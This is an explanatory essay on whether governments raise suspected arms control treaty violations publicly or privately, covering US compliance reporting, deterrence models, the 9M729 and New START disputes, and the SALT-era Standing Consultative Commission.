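# Public confrontation versus private handling of treaty-compliance disputes in arms control

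## The channels for raising a suspected treaty breach

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy, and each party must judge whether the others are complying. Occasionally one concludes that another probably is not. The dispute usually starts in secret inside one government, where analysts report, for example, that a missile has flown farther than its treaty permits, and their superiors must decide whom to tell. They can make a public charge, which is an official, public statement that a named state has broken or probably broken its commitment. Or they can choose private handling and raise the matter only with the accused state or a confidential body. The United States has done both since its first agreements with the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear arms in 1972. Governments would face the same choice under the agreements that researchers have drafted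 to limit the computing power or training of advanced AI systems.

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow never had an independent body to judge compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how each side collected its own data, decided for itself whether the other was complying, and could discuss the matter in a joint commission. The side that alleges a breach therefore also chooses where to raise it.

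### Audience and level

The phrase "going public" conflates two decisions, which are whom to tell and how senior an official should raise the matter. The audience may be the accused state alone, a confidential body, allies, the legislature, or the world. Technical officials, ministers or heads of government may raise the matter. These decisions are independent. A foreign ministry can publish a charge that its president then leaves off the agenda of the next summit, and a president can privately raise with another leader a suspicion that almost nobody else in either country has heard.

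The level at which a suspected breach is raised matters because officials and leaders have different powers. Officials can compare data and work out a technical fix, but they cannot order the army to scrap a missile or accept, on their country's behalf, a compromise that leaves some facts in dispute. Podvig and Woolf treat settling compliance disputes as at least as much a search for political agreement as a technical exercise, and find that it falters when leaders do not want the compromise.

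An accusation can also reach the accused state, allies and the public within hours. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests in a speech in Geneva. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American accusation of its kind. The State Department briefed the Chinese, Russian and some allied embassies on the main points of the speech the same day, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Officials well below the president delivered both the speech and the briefings.

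### Ambiguity, violation and material breach

How a state raises a suspected breach depends largely on what its analysts have found. A case is ambiguous when the facts are unclear or the treaty's wording leaves room for argument. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) calls such a case a "compliance concern", meaning that the government has reason to think a state may have broken its obligation but has reached no determination. The report reserves "violation" for conduct that the government has determined to be contrary to a legally binding agreement. It uses "adherence" instead of "compliance" for commitments that are only politically binding.

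Suspicions based on ambiguous evidence can prove unfounded. In the 1980s American officials suspected the Soviet Union of conduct at odds with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a survey he wrote as an assistant secretary of state, Christopher Ford (2020) recounts that the two countries began joint verification experiments in 1987 and that these resolved the concern. The Soviets had not been cheating, but the suspicion had already appeared in more than one American compliance report.

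A technical violation breaks a rule without defeating the treaty's main purpose. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved nuclear testing underground, and in 1990 the United States found the Soviet Union in violation because some of its underground tests had vented radioactive material into the atmosphere. The next year's U.S. report extended that finding back to the treaty's entry into force, which meant the treaty had survived nearly three decades of violations.

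A material breach, as defined in Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, covers the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose and entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. The United States invoked it in December 2018 against Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which it judged belonged to the class of weapons the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was meant to abolish.

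These categories describe a breach's legal status, which may differ from its military significance. Podvig and Woolf add that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment and sometimes rest on political considerations.

### Why the evidence is hard to show

A government gets much of its information about a rival's weapons from its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which operate from outside the rival's territory and are known as national technical means. The earliest US-Soviet agreements relied on these alone. Later treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections, but those can lapse. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, and each side had to rely on its own national technical means for the treaty's remaining 18 years.

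Evidence of this kind may convince the people cleared to see it but still be almost unusable in an argument. The other side can use a published photograph to work out how sharp the camera is, or a quoted intercept to learn which of its communications to protect. Intelligence agencies call the people and techniques behind a piece of intelligence "sources and methods", and they would often rather leave a charge unproven than compromise a sensor. In the 9M729 case, the United States showed its evidence to some NATO allies but, by Podvig and Woolf's account, never released it to Russia or the public.

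The restriction can loosen over time. AP's *US reveals details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that another American official, Christopher Yeaw, presented newly declassified information in Geneva in 2026 about a suspected test from nearly six years earlier.

### From the commission room to withdrawal

The table sets out the main channels, from the least visible to the most.

| Channel | Who hears | Usual level | Can the accuser take it back? |
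|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | The accused state | Technical officials | Yes, with little embarrassment |
| Démarche | The accused state | Diplomats or ministers | Largely, though the other side now knows of the suspicion |
| Leader's letter or private conversation | The accused state's leader | Heads of state or government | With difficulty once the other leader has denied the charge |
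| Briefing of allies and legislators | A limited circle | Officials or ministers | Not if somebody leaks it |
| Report to an international inspectorate | The inspectors, then perhaps their member states | Officials | Rarely, since the inspectors decide what follows |
| Published compliance finding | Everyone | Foreign ministry | Only through a later finding |
| Declaration of material breach | Everyone | Ministers or leaders | Yes, while the treaty still stands |
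| Withdrawal | Everyone | Heads of state or government | Until the notice period runs out |

A consultative commission is a standing body, created by a treaty, in which the parties discuss compliance questions in confidence. The 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements had one, as did the INF Treaty and the strategic arms reduction treaties, START and New START. Most of the questions they handle are technical, and an explanation or a change in procedure resolves them.

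They can also settle much larger disputes if both governments want them to. START barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of long-range missile. In 2007 Russia flight-tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have fielded. Washington apparently decided not to pursue the issue. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher distinctively and fit a red-painted section to the front of the missile's canister so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. The dispute never became a formal compliance concern, but the United States had to accept the missile.

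A démarche is a formal protest or request from one government to another. It moves the complaint into ordinary diplomacy, where the accusing government states its suspicion in its own name and asks for an answer. This warns a guilty state and gives it time to prepare a denial or move equipment. Raising the matter in a commission carries the same risk, but there the accuser can present its concern as one more item on a technical agenda.

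Talks between leaders involve the person who can overrule a weapons programme, but they use up time and goodwill that the leaders might have spent on other business. Results have varied. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised George H. W. Bush by letter to dismantle a radar that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Barack Obama's 2014 letter to Vladimir Putin about the 9M729 missile brought no such concession.

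Briefing allies and legislators builds support for the government's next steps. Allies who have seen the evidence can vouch for it when the public cannot see it, as NATO members did over Russia's 9M729 missile. But each briefing also adds people who may leak the information or demand action sooner than the government had planned.

A state can take a suspected breach to an international inspectorate only if the treaty provides one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Inspectors can go where the accuser cannot, and their findings carry weight with governments that distrust the accuser. But the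 accuser has to share some of its intelligence and gives up control of the timetable and the verdict.

Publishing a compliance finding makes the dispute public, and the accused state often responds with accusations of its own. In 2010 Moscow issued its own catalogue of alleged American violations. Ford (2010), in *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis*, dismissed it as tit-for-tat that listed supposed facts and then declared them violations, seldom saying which provision they broke. He argued that a credible finding has to explain both the legal obligation and the reasoning behind the conclusion. American findings have drawn a similar complaint. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted the 2020 report for offering little evidence.

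A public accusation does not necessarily stop a treaty from working. In May 2021, Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of exceeding New START's ceiling on launchers and bombers by 101. The Russian news outlet RBC reports in *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III* that the two sides were still exchanging data on their arsenals in March and September 2022.

States can also respond to a violation with countermeasures without leaving the treaty. After Russia refused inspections and then suspended its participation in New START in early 2023, the United States withheld its own data updates, notifications and missile telemetry and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. These countermeasures did not affect the treaty's central limits. According to the State Department, the United States offered to reverse every step if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did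 not. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, calls the treaty a hollow shell from that point until it expired in February 2026.

A government that declares a material breach claims the legal right to suspend or end the treaty but does not have to use it. It can still relent if the other side gives way, but if a government declares a breach and then does nothing, others will take its next declaration less seriously. Withdrawal usually requires a notice period, which leaves a last chance to resolve the dispute. When the United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, it reserved the right to reconsider until the withdrawal took effect in November. Once a withdrawal takes effect, the state loses its treaty rights to data and inspections and its seat on any treaty commission,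 and it would have to negotiate to rejoin.

A government is not obliged to use these channels in order. American diplomats raised the 9M729 in 2013, the president's letter and the public charge followed in 2014, and the treaty's commission first met formally to discuss it in late 2016.

### The annual report to Congress

U.S. law limits a president's freedom to keep quiet about a suspected breach. The first published report on Soviet compliance dates from 1984, and Congress made such reports an annual requirement the following year. The present law, section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, dates from 1994 and covers all countries. By 15 April each year, the president must send Congress an assessment of how other nations are keeping their arms control commitments. The secretary of state prepares the assessment but needs the director of national intelligence to concur, so the secretary cannot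 leave out a case alone.

Since Congress tightened the law in 1999, the report has had to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance with agreements to which the United States is a party, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Each significant question must reappear every year until the government has resolved it and reported the resolution to Congress in detail. The 2025 report, for example, includes an entry on Burma because of doubts the State Department set out in 2011 and 2012 about past nuclear work. The entry contains no new concerns or analysis, and it finds no support for a conclusion that Burma violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024.

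Other provisions make the report harder to avoid. If the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must submit a separate assessment by 15 June. A 2014 law covers cases that arise between reports. A defense secretary who has substantial reason to believe that foreign activity threatens national security and may be inconsistent with an arms control treaty must notify the president, who refers the case to the secretary of state for review. Congress must receive the result within 60 days of the referral. After a finding of non-compliance, the Treasury must name people and companies that contributed to the breach, and federal agencies, with some exceptions, may not give them contracts.

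All this makes it hard to keep a suspicion from Congress, but keeping one from the public is much easier because the law allows classified annexes, which the State Department attaches at the SECRET and TOP SECRET levels. The 1985 report already acknowledged that the government was withholding some compliance issues from the unclassified version. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report*, an essay by a former senior official in the bureau that drafts the report, says the government has classified more than one country assessment in its entirety because merely mentioning the issue would have revealed too much. The alleged Chinese tests show how much the public version can leave out. An August 2019 report voiced "concerns" about Chinese testing activity, but the public edition of April 2025 did not mention any such testing, as The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing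 Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out. Ten months later, DiNanno made the accusation in Geneva.

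## Arguments for and against making a breach public

The argument over what to do about a detected breach goes back to Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Around 1960, much of the debate about a nuclear test ban concerned how to detect secret tests. But Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which both supporters and opponents of arms control have cited since.

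### Detection without a response

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that whether a violator gains from a breach depends on what the injured state does after detecting it. A state thinking of cheating will therefore consider whether it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. If it thinks it can, even near-certain detection will not stop it.

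Iklé doubted that the injured state, particularly a democracy, would do much about a breach. By the time the state detects it, the breach is an accomplished fact, and punishing it may endanger longer-term policies that seem more important. Part of the public will oppose any military step for fear of nuclear war. He did not expect foreign opinion to make up for a weak response, because "memory is so short".

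Iklé also thought political and economic sanctions would probably fail without military measures behind them. The injured state could restore the military position that would have existed without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. Iklé expected this to deter little, since the cheater would gain if it went undetected and lose nothing if it was caught. A response that left the cheater worse off, such as a sustained arms build-up, would deter more. But the injured state would have to accept both higher defence spending and the risk of sharper military competition, which he called a "double sacrifice".

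The argument reduces to an inequality. The prospect of a response deters cheating when

p × r × C > G

Here p is the chance of detection, r is the chance that detection leads to a response, C is the harm the response would do to the cheater, and G is the gain from cheating. All four are the would-be cheater's own estimates.

In an invented example, p = 0.9, C = 100 and G = 30. If the state estimates r at 0.2, its expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18, which is less than the gain of 30, so it benefits from cheating. If it estimates r at 0.5, the expected loss is 45, which exceeds the gain. The two are equal when r is 30 ÷ 90, or one third. Better satellites cannot make up for a weak response in this example, because with r at 0.2 even certain detection raises the expected loss only to 20.

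The inequality also supports Iklé's low opinion of merely restoring the balance. If a response only cancels the cheater's gain, C equals G, and p × r × G cannot exceed G because neither probability can be greater than 1.

A private threat would deter as well as a public one if the other side believed it. But a democratic government can hardly raise its defence budget or abandon a treaty without explaining why, so it usually has to make a public case for a response large enough to deter. Iklé wrote that the evidence had to impress the public as "authoritative and impartial".

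### Allies, audiences and legislators

Telling other governments about a breach can add to the pressure on the accused state. It has to explain itself to them as well as to the accuser, and they may be able to withhold trade or prestige. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give an example from wildlife protection. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Japan, a major importer, had the legal right to opt out. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and other parties suggested they would refuse Japan's offer to host their next meeting. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its environment agency said he wanted to avoid isolation.

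Japan's imports were not in dispute, whereas a government that alleges secret cheating has to persuade other governments to believe it. Roberts argues that many American allies had learned not to believe such charges from the United States. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and doubts about American evidence persisted into the Clinton years. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join sanctions. Others have little at stake. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

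One argument for making breaches public is that it makes a government's reports of compliance more believable to legislators, who ratify treaties and fund verification. Legislators see little of what happens in a confidential commission, so they have to take compliance on trust if the government never reports a breach. If a concealed breach later leaks, they have reason to doubt the government's assurances about every other treaty, including the next one it wants them to approve.

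American experience gives this argument only limited support. Roberts describes a Cold War debate in which one camp saw violations as proof that arms control was a delusion, while the other assumed that anyone alleging a violation wanted to wreck the treaties. Being open about violations does little to persuade people who have already made up their minds. Roberts considers the Senate's reluctance to approve treaties a legacy of that debate. More than half a dozen treaties were awaiting action when Bill Clinton's second term began in 1997, and by its end the Senate had acted on only one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it rejected.

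### Reasons for keeping a dispute private

A private complaint lets the accused state stop the disputed activity without admitting guilt. It can blame a misunderstanding or an overzealous subordinate, and the accuser can accept the excuse if the activity ends. After a public charge, stopping looks like a confession, and leaders who might have dropped the activity quietly may decide to defend it.

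*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) describes two nuclear programmes that fit the argument for discretion. In 1975 American officials concluded that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear weapon. They avoided official public criticism of an ally, threatened in private to cut loans and military aid, and consulted the countries that might supply the technology. They also leaked the story to the press. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. The United States pressed Brazil more openly over its programme. Brazil resisted, and the pressure angered both Brazil and Argentina so much that they began cooperating on nuclear technology. But unlike Brazil, South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade, so leverage may explain the difference better than discretion does.

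Handling a breach privately also protects intelligence sources and methods. *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, published by War on the Rocks, describes this as a key problem in the 9M729 case. In the inequality, disclosure may raise r but lower p for the next breach. A government can sometimes limit the damage by passing its intelligence to international inspectors, as happened with Iran's Fordow plant.

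Finally, states usually have other business with the country they suspect. A public quarrel over one treaty can stall talks on a more important one, and may lead to repeated retaliation by both sides. Iklé saw this as a reason injured states would fail to respond, but it is sometimes a good reason for restraint. If the breach is minor, a government may sensibly value a new agreement more than a public victory over the old one. The talks can also serve as leverage if the accused state wants them badly enough.

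### Whether publicity makes a response more likely

Because a public charge follows the breach it describes, it can deter only future breaches, by changing what the cheater or another state expects to happen if it cheats. The case for publicity therefore rests largely on whether it changes those expectations.

It might do so by making inaction embarrassing. A president who has told the country that a rival is cheating will face questions about what he intends to do. But the charge commits him only to the claim that the other side cheated, which he can repeat every year without acting. Chayes and Chayes point out that, from the Reagan administration onwards, presidential reports listed a long series of alleged Soviet violations but prompted no serious move to withdraw from the treaties concerned. A government reading those reports could reasonably have concluded that the United States would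 complain but stay in the treaties, in which case publicity lowered that government's estimate of r.

A public charge can also start a debate about the wrong issue. In October 1983, White House staff sent Ronald Reagan an article in which Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the debate over Soviet violations had become technical and legal quibbling, when it should have been about the state of American military forces after two decades of arms control.

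Even when publicity produces demands for action, the popular response may not be the one that hurts the violator most. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with the 9M729 cruise missile. In August a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2014) reported growing calls to retaliate by withdrawing from the INF Treaty or other agreements. It recommended improving the detection and tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would deny Russia some of the benefit of its breach. Withdrawing from the INF Treaty would be more dramatic, but it would also free Russia from the treaty's limits.

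The table extends the earlier example. All the numbers are invented, and G is 30 throughout.

| What the would-be cheater expects | p | r | C | Expected cost | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response is unlikely | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 18 | No |
| Publicity has made a response more likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 45 | Yes |
| The same, but disclosure exposed a source | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | No |
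| The same, but the likely response hurts less | 0.9 | 0.5 | 60 | 27 | No |

Publicity helps in the second row but achieves too little in the last two, although r rises by the same amount in all three. These examples show only what is possible. The disputes since 1972 are a rough test of what governments actually achieved by going public.

### How exposure can weaken a treaty

Most scholars of international institutions have expected exposure to strengthen rules, because it allows other states to punish the violator and reassures those that comply that they will hear about cheating. Research on human rights mostly supports this view, finding that public condemnation tends to move the target towards compliance. Carnegie and Carson accept that this view is often right, but they identify two ways exposure can lead other states to break the rules as well.

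One argument against making a breach public has been called the pessimism mechanism. States comply partly because they expect disgrace if they do not, and they expect disgrace partly because they believe nearly all other states comply. News of hidden cheating corrects that belief and makes a violation seem less shameful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty has 21 members and that a cheater's loss from disgrace is 40 multiplied by the share of the other 20 members believed to be complying. One member would gain 35 by cheating. It believes that one other member cheats, so it expects to lose 40 × 19/20 = 38, and it complies. An inspector then reveals three more cheaters. The expected loss falls to 40 × 16/20 = 32, and the member starts cheating. Another member, which would gain 31, still complied when it knew of four cheaters. Once it learns of the fifth, its expected loss falls to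 30 and it cheats too. Revealing three cheaters has led two more members to cheat, although none of the cheating threatened anyone directly.

The effect of the announcement depends on how much cheating members already assume and how many members the treaty has. If the members had already assumed that four of them were cheating, the announcement would have changed nothing. In a treaty with 101 members, the same three exposures would have lowered the penalty of disgrace only from 39.6 to 38.4, and both members would have kept complying. Carnegie and Carson likewise expect the danger to be greatest when a rule is new and few states follow it.

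The other route is the threat mechanism, in which a state that learns its neighbour is building a forbidden weapon may want one for its own defence. A single exposure is enough to set this off, however many other states comply. The mechanism matters especially in arms control, because a secret arsenal endangers other countries in a way that most human rights abuses do not. The encouraging findings about human rights may therefore not apply here.

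Carnegie and Carson build both mechanisms into a game between an enforcer, a possible violator and a bystander. If the violator cheats, only the enforcer sees it, and the enforcer then chooses whether to reveal the breach or conceal it. If the enforcer reveals it, the violator can either return to compliance and escape punishment or keep cheating and be punished. The bystander then decides whether to break the rules too. It values the rules more when more states follow them, but it gains from arming itself if the violator is armed. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and concealing a breach leaves it slightly worse off.

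The enforcer should conceal a breach only when exposure would not make the violator stop and would lead an otherwise compliant bystander to cheat. If exposure would force the violator to stop, the enforcer should reveal the breach, because the bystander would learn of the violation and its correction together. If the bystander would comply whether or not it knew, exposure does no harm.

Carnegie and Carson tested whether American officials behaved like this by examining declassified intelligence assessments and policy papers on secret nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 onwards. They recorded whether officials thought a programme was reversible and whether they expected other states to copy it, then compared those judgements with what the United States did.

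| What U.S. officials expected | What the United States did | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| The state would not stop, and others might follow | Concealed what it knew | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |
| The state would not stop, but others were unlikely to follow | Shared what it knew | Argentina, Brazil |
| The state would probably stop under pressure | Shared what it knew | Algeria, Iraq after 1990, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan |

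The American response to Israel's nuclear program illustrates the case for concealment. By 1969 American intelligence had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could give it up. Officials feared that if the weapon became public knowledge, Arab states would seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee or, in time, weapons of their own, and countries farther away would be less likely to sign the NPT. Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September 1969 Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding to keep the arsenal secret. The *New York Times* reported its existence the following year, but the officials had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other countries.

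Carnegie and Carson also argue that a wish to protect friends does not fully explain Washington's secrecy, because India and Iraq were not American allies. They concede that friendship may explain part of the Pakistani case. Failure to stop a programme does not explain the secrecy either, since the United States publicised the Argentine and Brazilian programmes without expecting to reverse them.

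The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but they cannot show that the officials were right, because nobody knows how many states would have sought nuclear weapons if Washington had announced Israel's arsenal in 1969. The sample is also small, with 13 programmes and one enforcer. Four of the five states whose programmes Washington concealed were outside the NPT at the time, so they were defying a norm against the spread of nuclear weapons but had not broken a treaty promise.

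The study's definition of publicity is also a problem because it includes telling other governments in confidence, informing international organisations and leaking to the press. South Korea therefore counts as a publicised case even though the United States avoided any official public accusation. The evidence supports a claim about when governments hide violations from everyone else, but it is much less useful for deciding whether they should confront a violator openly or in private.

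The model also applies only if a bystander might start cheating once the breach is public. A treaty between two states has no bystander among its parties, and the state most threatened by the breach is usually the one that detected it. Exposure can still affect countries outside such a treaty, but the argument for concealment is strongest in agreements with many members.

Concealing breaches has a long-term drawback. If states know that a treaty's enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect cheating where none exists and arm themselves against it. The enforcer cannot convincingly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to stay silent about breaches it cannot reverse. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international inspectorate with less freedom to choose what it reports may reduce the problem.

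### Misunderstandings and deliberate cheating

How a government should raise a breach also depends on why it happened. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. Treaty language is often ambiguous, some governments lack the money or skill to do what they promised, and large changes take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

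Ambiguity matters more in arms control. In the 1980s Pentagon lawyers checked each test of space-based missile defences against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They approved tests partly because of design limits that an outside observer might not detect, and they applied classified rules. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. They consider every alleged Soviet violation of the period, except the Krasnoyarsk radar, open to argument.

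Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour. They would use clearer rules, technical help and persuasion in most cases and reserve coercion for the worst. Other scholars call this the managerial view. It assumes that states are generally inclined to comply, which Chayes and Chayes acknowledge no evidence could prove.

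*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is usually high and punishment rare, but argues that this is largely because states choose treaties that are easy to keep. It compares the managerial scholars to a school board member who finds that an orchestra whose rehearsals the board has cut by 75 per cent plays no more wrong notes at concerts than one that rehearses fully. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the first orchestra has switched to easier music.

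A treaty's difficulty can be measured by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each threatens to punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. To sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, the threatened punishment must last two periods. With the payoffs assumed in the example, even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

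The early nuclear agreements were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles froze land-based launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it already had under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the inequality, if cheating on a shallow treaty brings a gain of only 10, even the weak response in the first example, with its expected loss of 18, is enough to deter it.

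The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its parties, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about, much as Iklé's later argument would predict.

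The INF Treaty and START are harder for this theory to explain, since both required deep cuts without strong provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it makes their theory hard to test on the agreements that matter most.

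The managerial view favours starting in private. The accused state explains its conduct and the other parties test the explanation, which settles cases where the breach was ambiguous or accidental. If the state runs out of plausible excuses, it must either comply or openly flout its obligation. Chayes and Chayes think even a powerful country finds open defiance very uncomfortable. A public charge should have the most force at this stage.

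The enforcement view gives limited support to publicity. Downs and colleagues cite Iklé's point that transparency matters because of the reaction it provokes, so a public charge with no penalty behind it should deter less than a credible private threat, and should deter little overall. Publicity becomes important if the government needs public support to carry out the penalty. That need grows with the depth of the treaty, because deeper treaties require larger penalties, which are harder to impose quietly.

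A government often cannot tell at first whether an apparent breach is a misunderstanding or deliberate cheating. Asking privately is an easy way to find out, but a cheater can answer slowly and keep building in the meantime.

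## The confidential commission under the SALT agreements

From early 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union used the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential joint body that first met in 1973, to question each other about suspected breaches of the agreements they had signed in May 1972. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers for offensive ones. According to a Pentagon paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, American negotiators proposed such a forum in the second week of the talks in 1969 because they expected any agreement this complex to produce disputes.

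### Mandate and rules

Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the parties would use the commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". That wording let either side ask about something odd without alleging a violation. The parties could also use the commission to volunteer information, discuss accidental interference with each other's satellites, agree on how to dismantle weapons and consider amendments.

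The two governments set up the commission in December 1972 and adopted its rules the following May. Each appointed a commissioner and a deputy and sent as many advisers as it liked. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had worked on foreign missiles at the CIA for 14 years, and his Soviet counterpart, G. I. Ustinov, was a general. They had to meet at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session. An official fact sheet, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), lists eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976, the shortest just over two weeks long and the longest eleven weeks. The delegations spent only a small part of this time on compliance disputes and most of it on practical matters, such as how to dismantle a missile silo so thoroughly that restoring it would take as long as building a new one.

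The rules required private proceedings and forbade the commission to publish them unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal later told senators that this rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what the U.S. government could disclose. His testimony and that of his successor, Robert Buchheim, appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Buchheim thought privacy had made the exchanges unusually candid. He said delegates even used the word "cheating" in sessions, but the Soviets did not take it well "out in the street".

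### From intelligence report to agreed answer

An American question usually began with something a satellite or other sensor had detected. Analysts compared it with the text of the agreements and passed any apparent problem to a working group drawn from the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff. Serious or disputed cases went to a more senior panel. The president decided whether to raise the question, and whether to use the commission or ordinary diplomacy. If he chose the commission, the American commissioner raised the question with his Soviet counterpart under presidential instructions. A senior intelligence officer served on the delegation to protect sources and methods.

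A Soviet reply could take days or months. The United States asked about a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula on 8 December 1975, and the Soviets answered on 19 December. In other cases the Americans asked for a reply at the next regular session.

The internal review took time, but it also identified false alarms. In October and November 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected events on Soviet territory that raised fears that the Soviet Union was trying to blind it with lasers. Analysts concluded that broken gas pipelines had caught fire, and the United States never raised the matter with Moscow, although the suspicion reached the newspapers.

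### Silos, radars and shelters

In early 1973 the Soviet Union began building silos of a new design at several missile sites. The Interim Agreement had banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos would have violated it if they were meant for missiles. Richard Nixon raised them with Leonid Brezhnev in Washington that June, and the Soviet government replied, correctly, that they were bunkers for launch crews. American analysts gradually came to agree, but they worried that the Soviet Union might later convert the bunkers, which could eventually number about 150, into launchers. The United States therefore took the question to a special session of the commission in January and February 1975 and closed it only in early 1977.

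The next dispute concerned an air-defence radar. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country might otherwise assemble a forbidden missile defence from permitted parts. In 1973 American sensors picked up a signal like that of the Soviet SA-5 air-defence radar during missile tests. By early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking long-range missiles in flight. The United States raised the matter that February and did not detect the activity after that month.

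At the following session the Soviet delegation denied any forbidden test and said the radar had been taking measurements for the test range. The United States had announced in 1972 that it would not object to such use. It declared the matter closed in late April. The Pentagon paper attached to Connor's memorandum called the explanation questionable because the Soviet Union had other radars that could take the measurements. The American question did not establish what the radar had been for. It probably ended the activity, although the Soviets may simply have finished collecting the data they wanted.

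Both 1972 agreements also prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded the other side's monitoring, though they exempted existing construction practices. The United States saw Soviet concealment increase substantially during 1974 and complained at the special session about several practices, including covering the hulls of submarines under construction. The Soviet delegation replied that none of this broke the agreements and that American shipyards used covers too. By April 1975 some of the practices had stopped and American analysts no longer saw concealment increasing, so the United States dropped the subject. Two years later it complained about a large net over a missile silo at a test range. The Soviet side insisted that the Interim Agreement did not apply but took the net down.

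The Soviet Union also complained about concealment. American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with shelters against the weather. The older shelters measured at most 700 square feet, but from 1973 the crews used prefabricated ones of about 2,700. The Soviet Union protested through diplomats that year and in the commission in January 1975. The United States answered that the shelters protected construction work and hid nothing. In early 1977 it cut their size by almost half but maintained that it had always complied. The Soviets replied that the smaller shelters still obstructed their view, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979, as the SALT II negotiations were ending.

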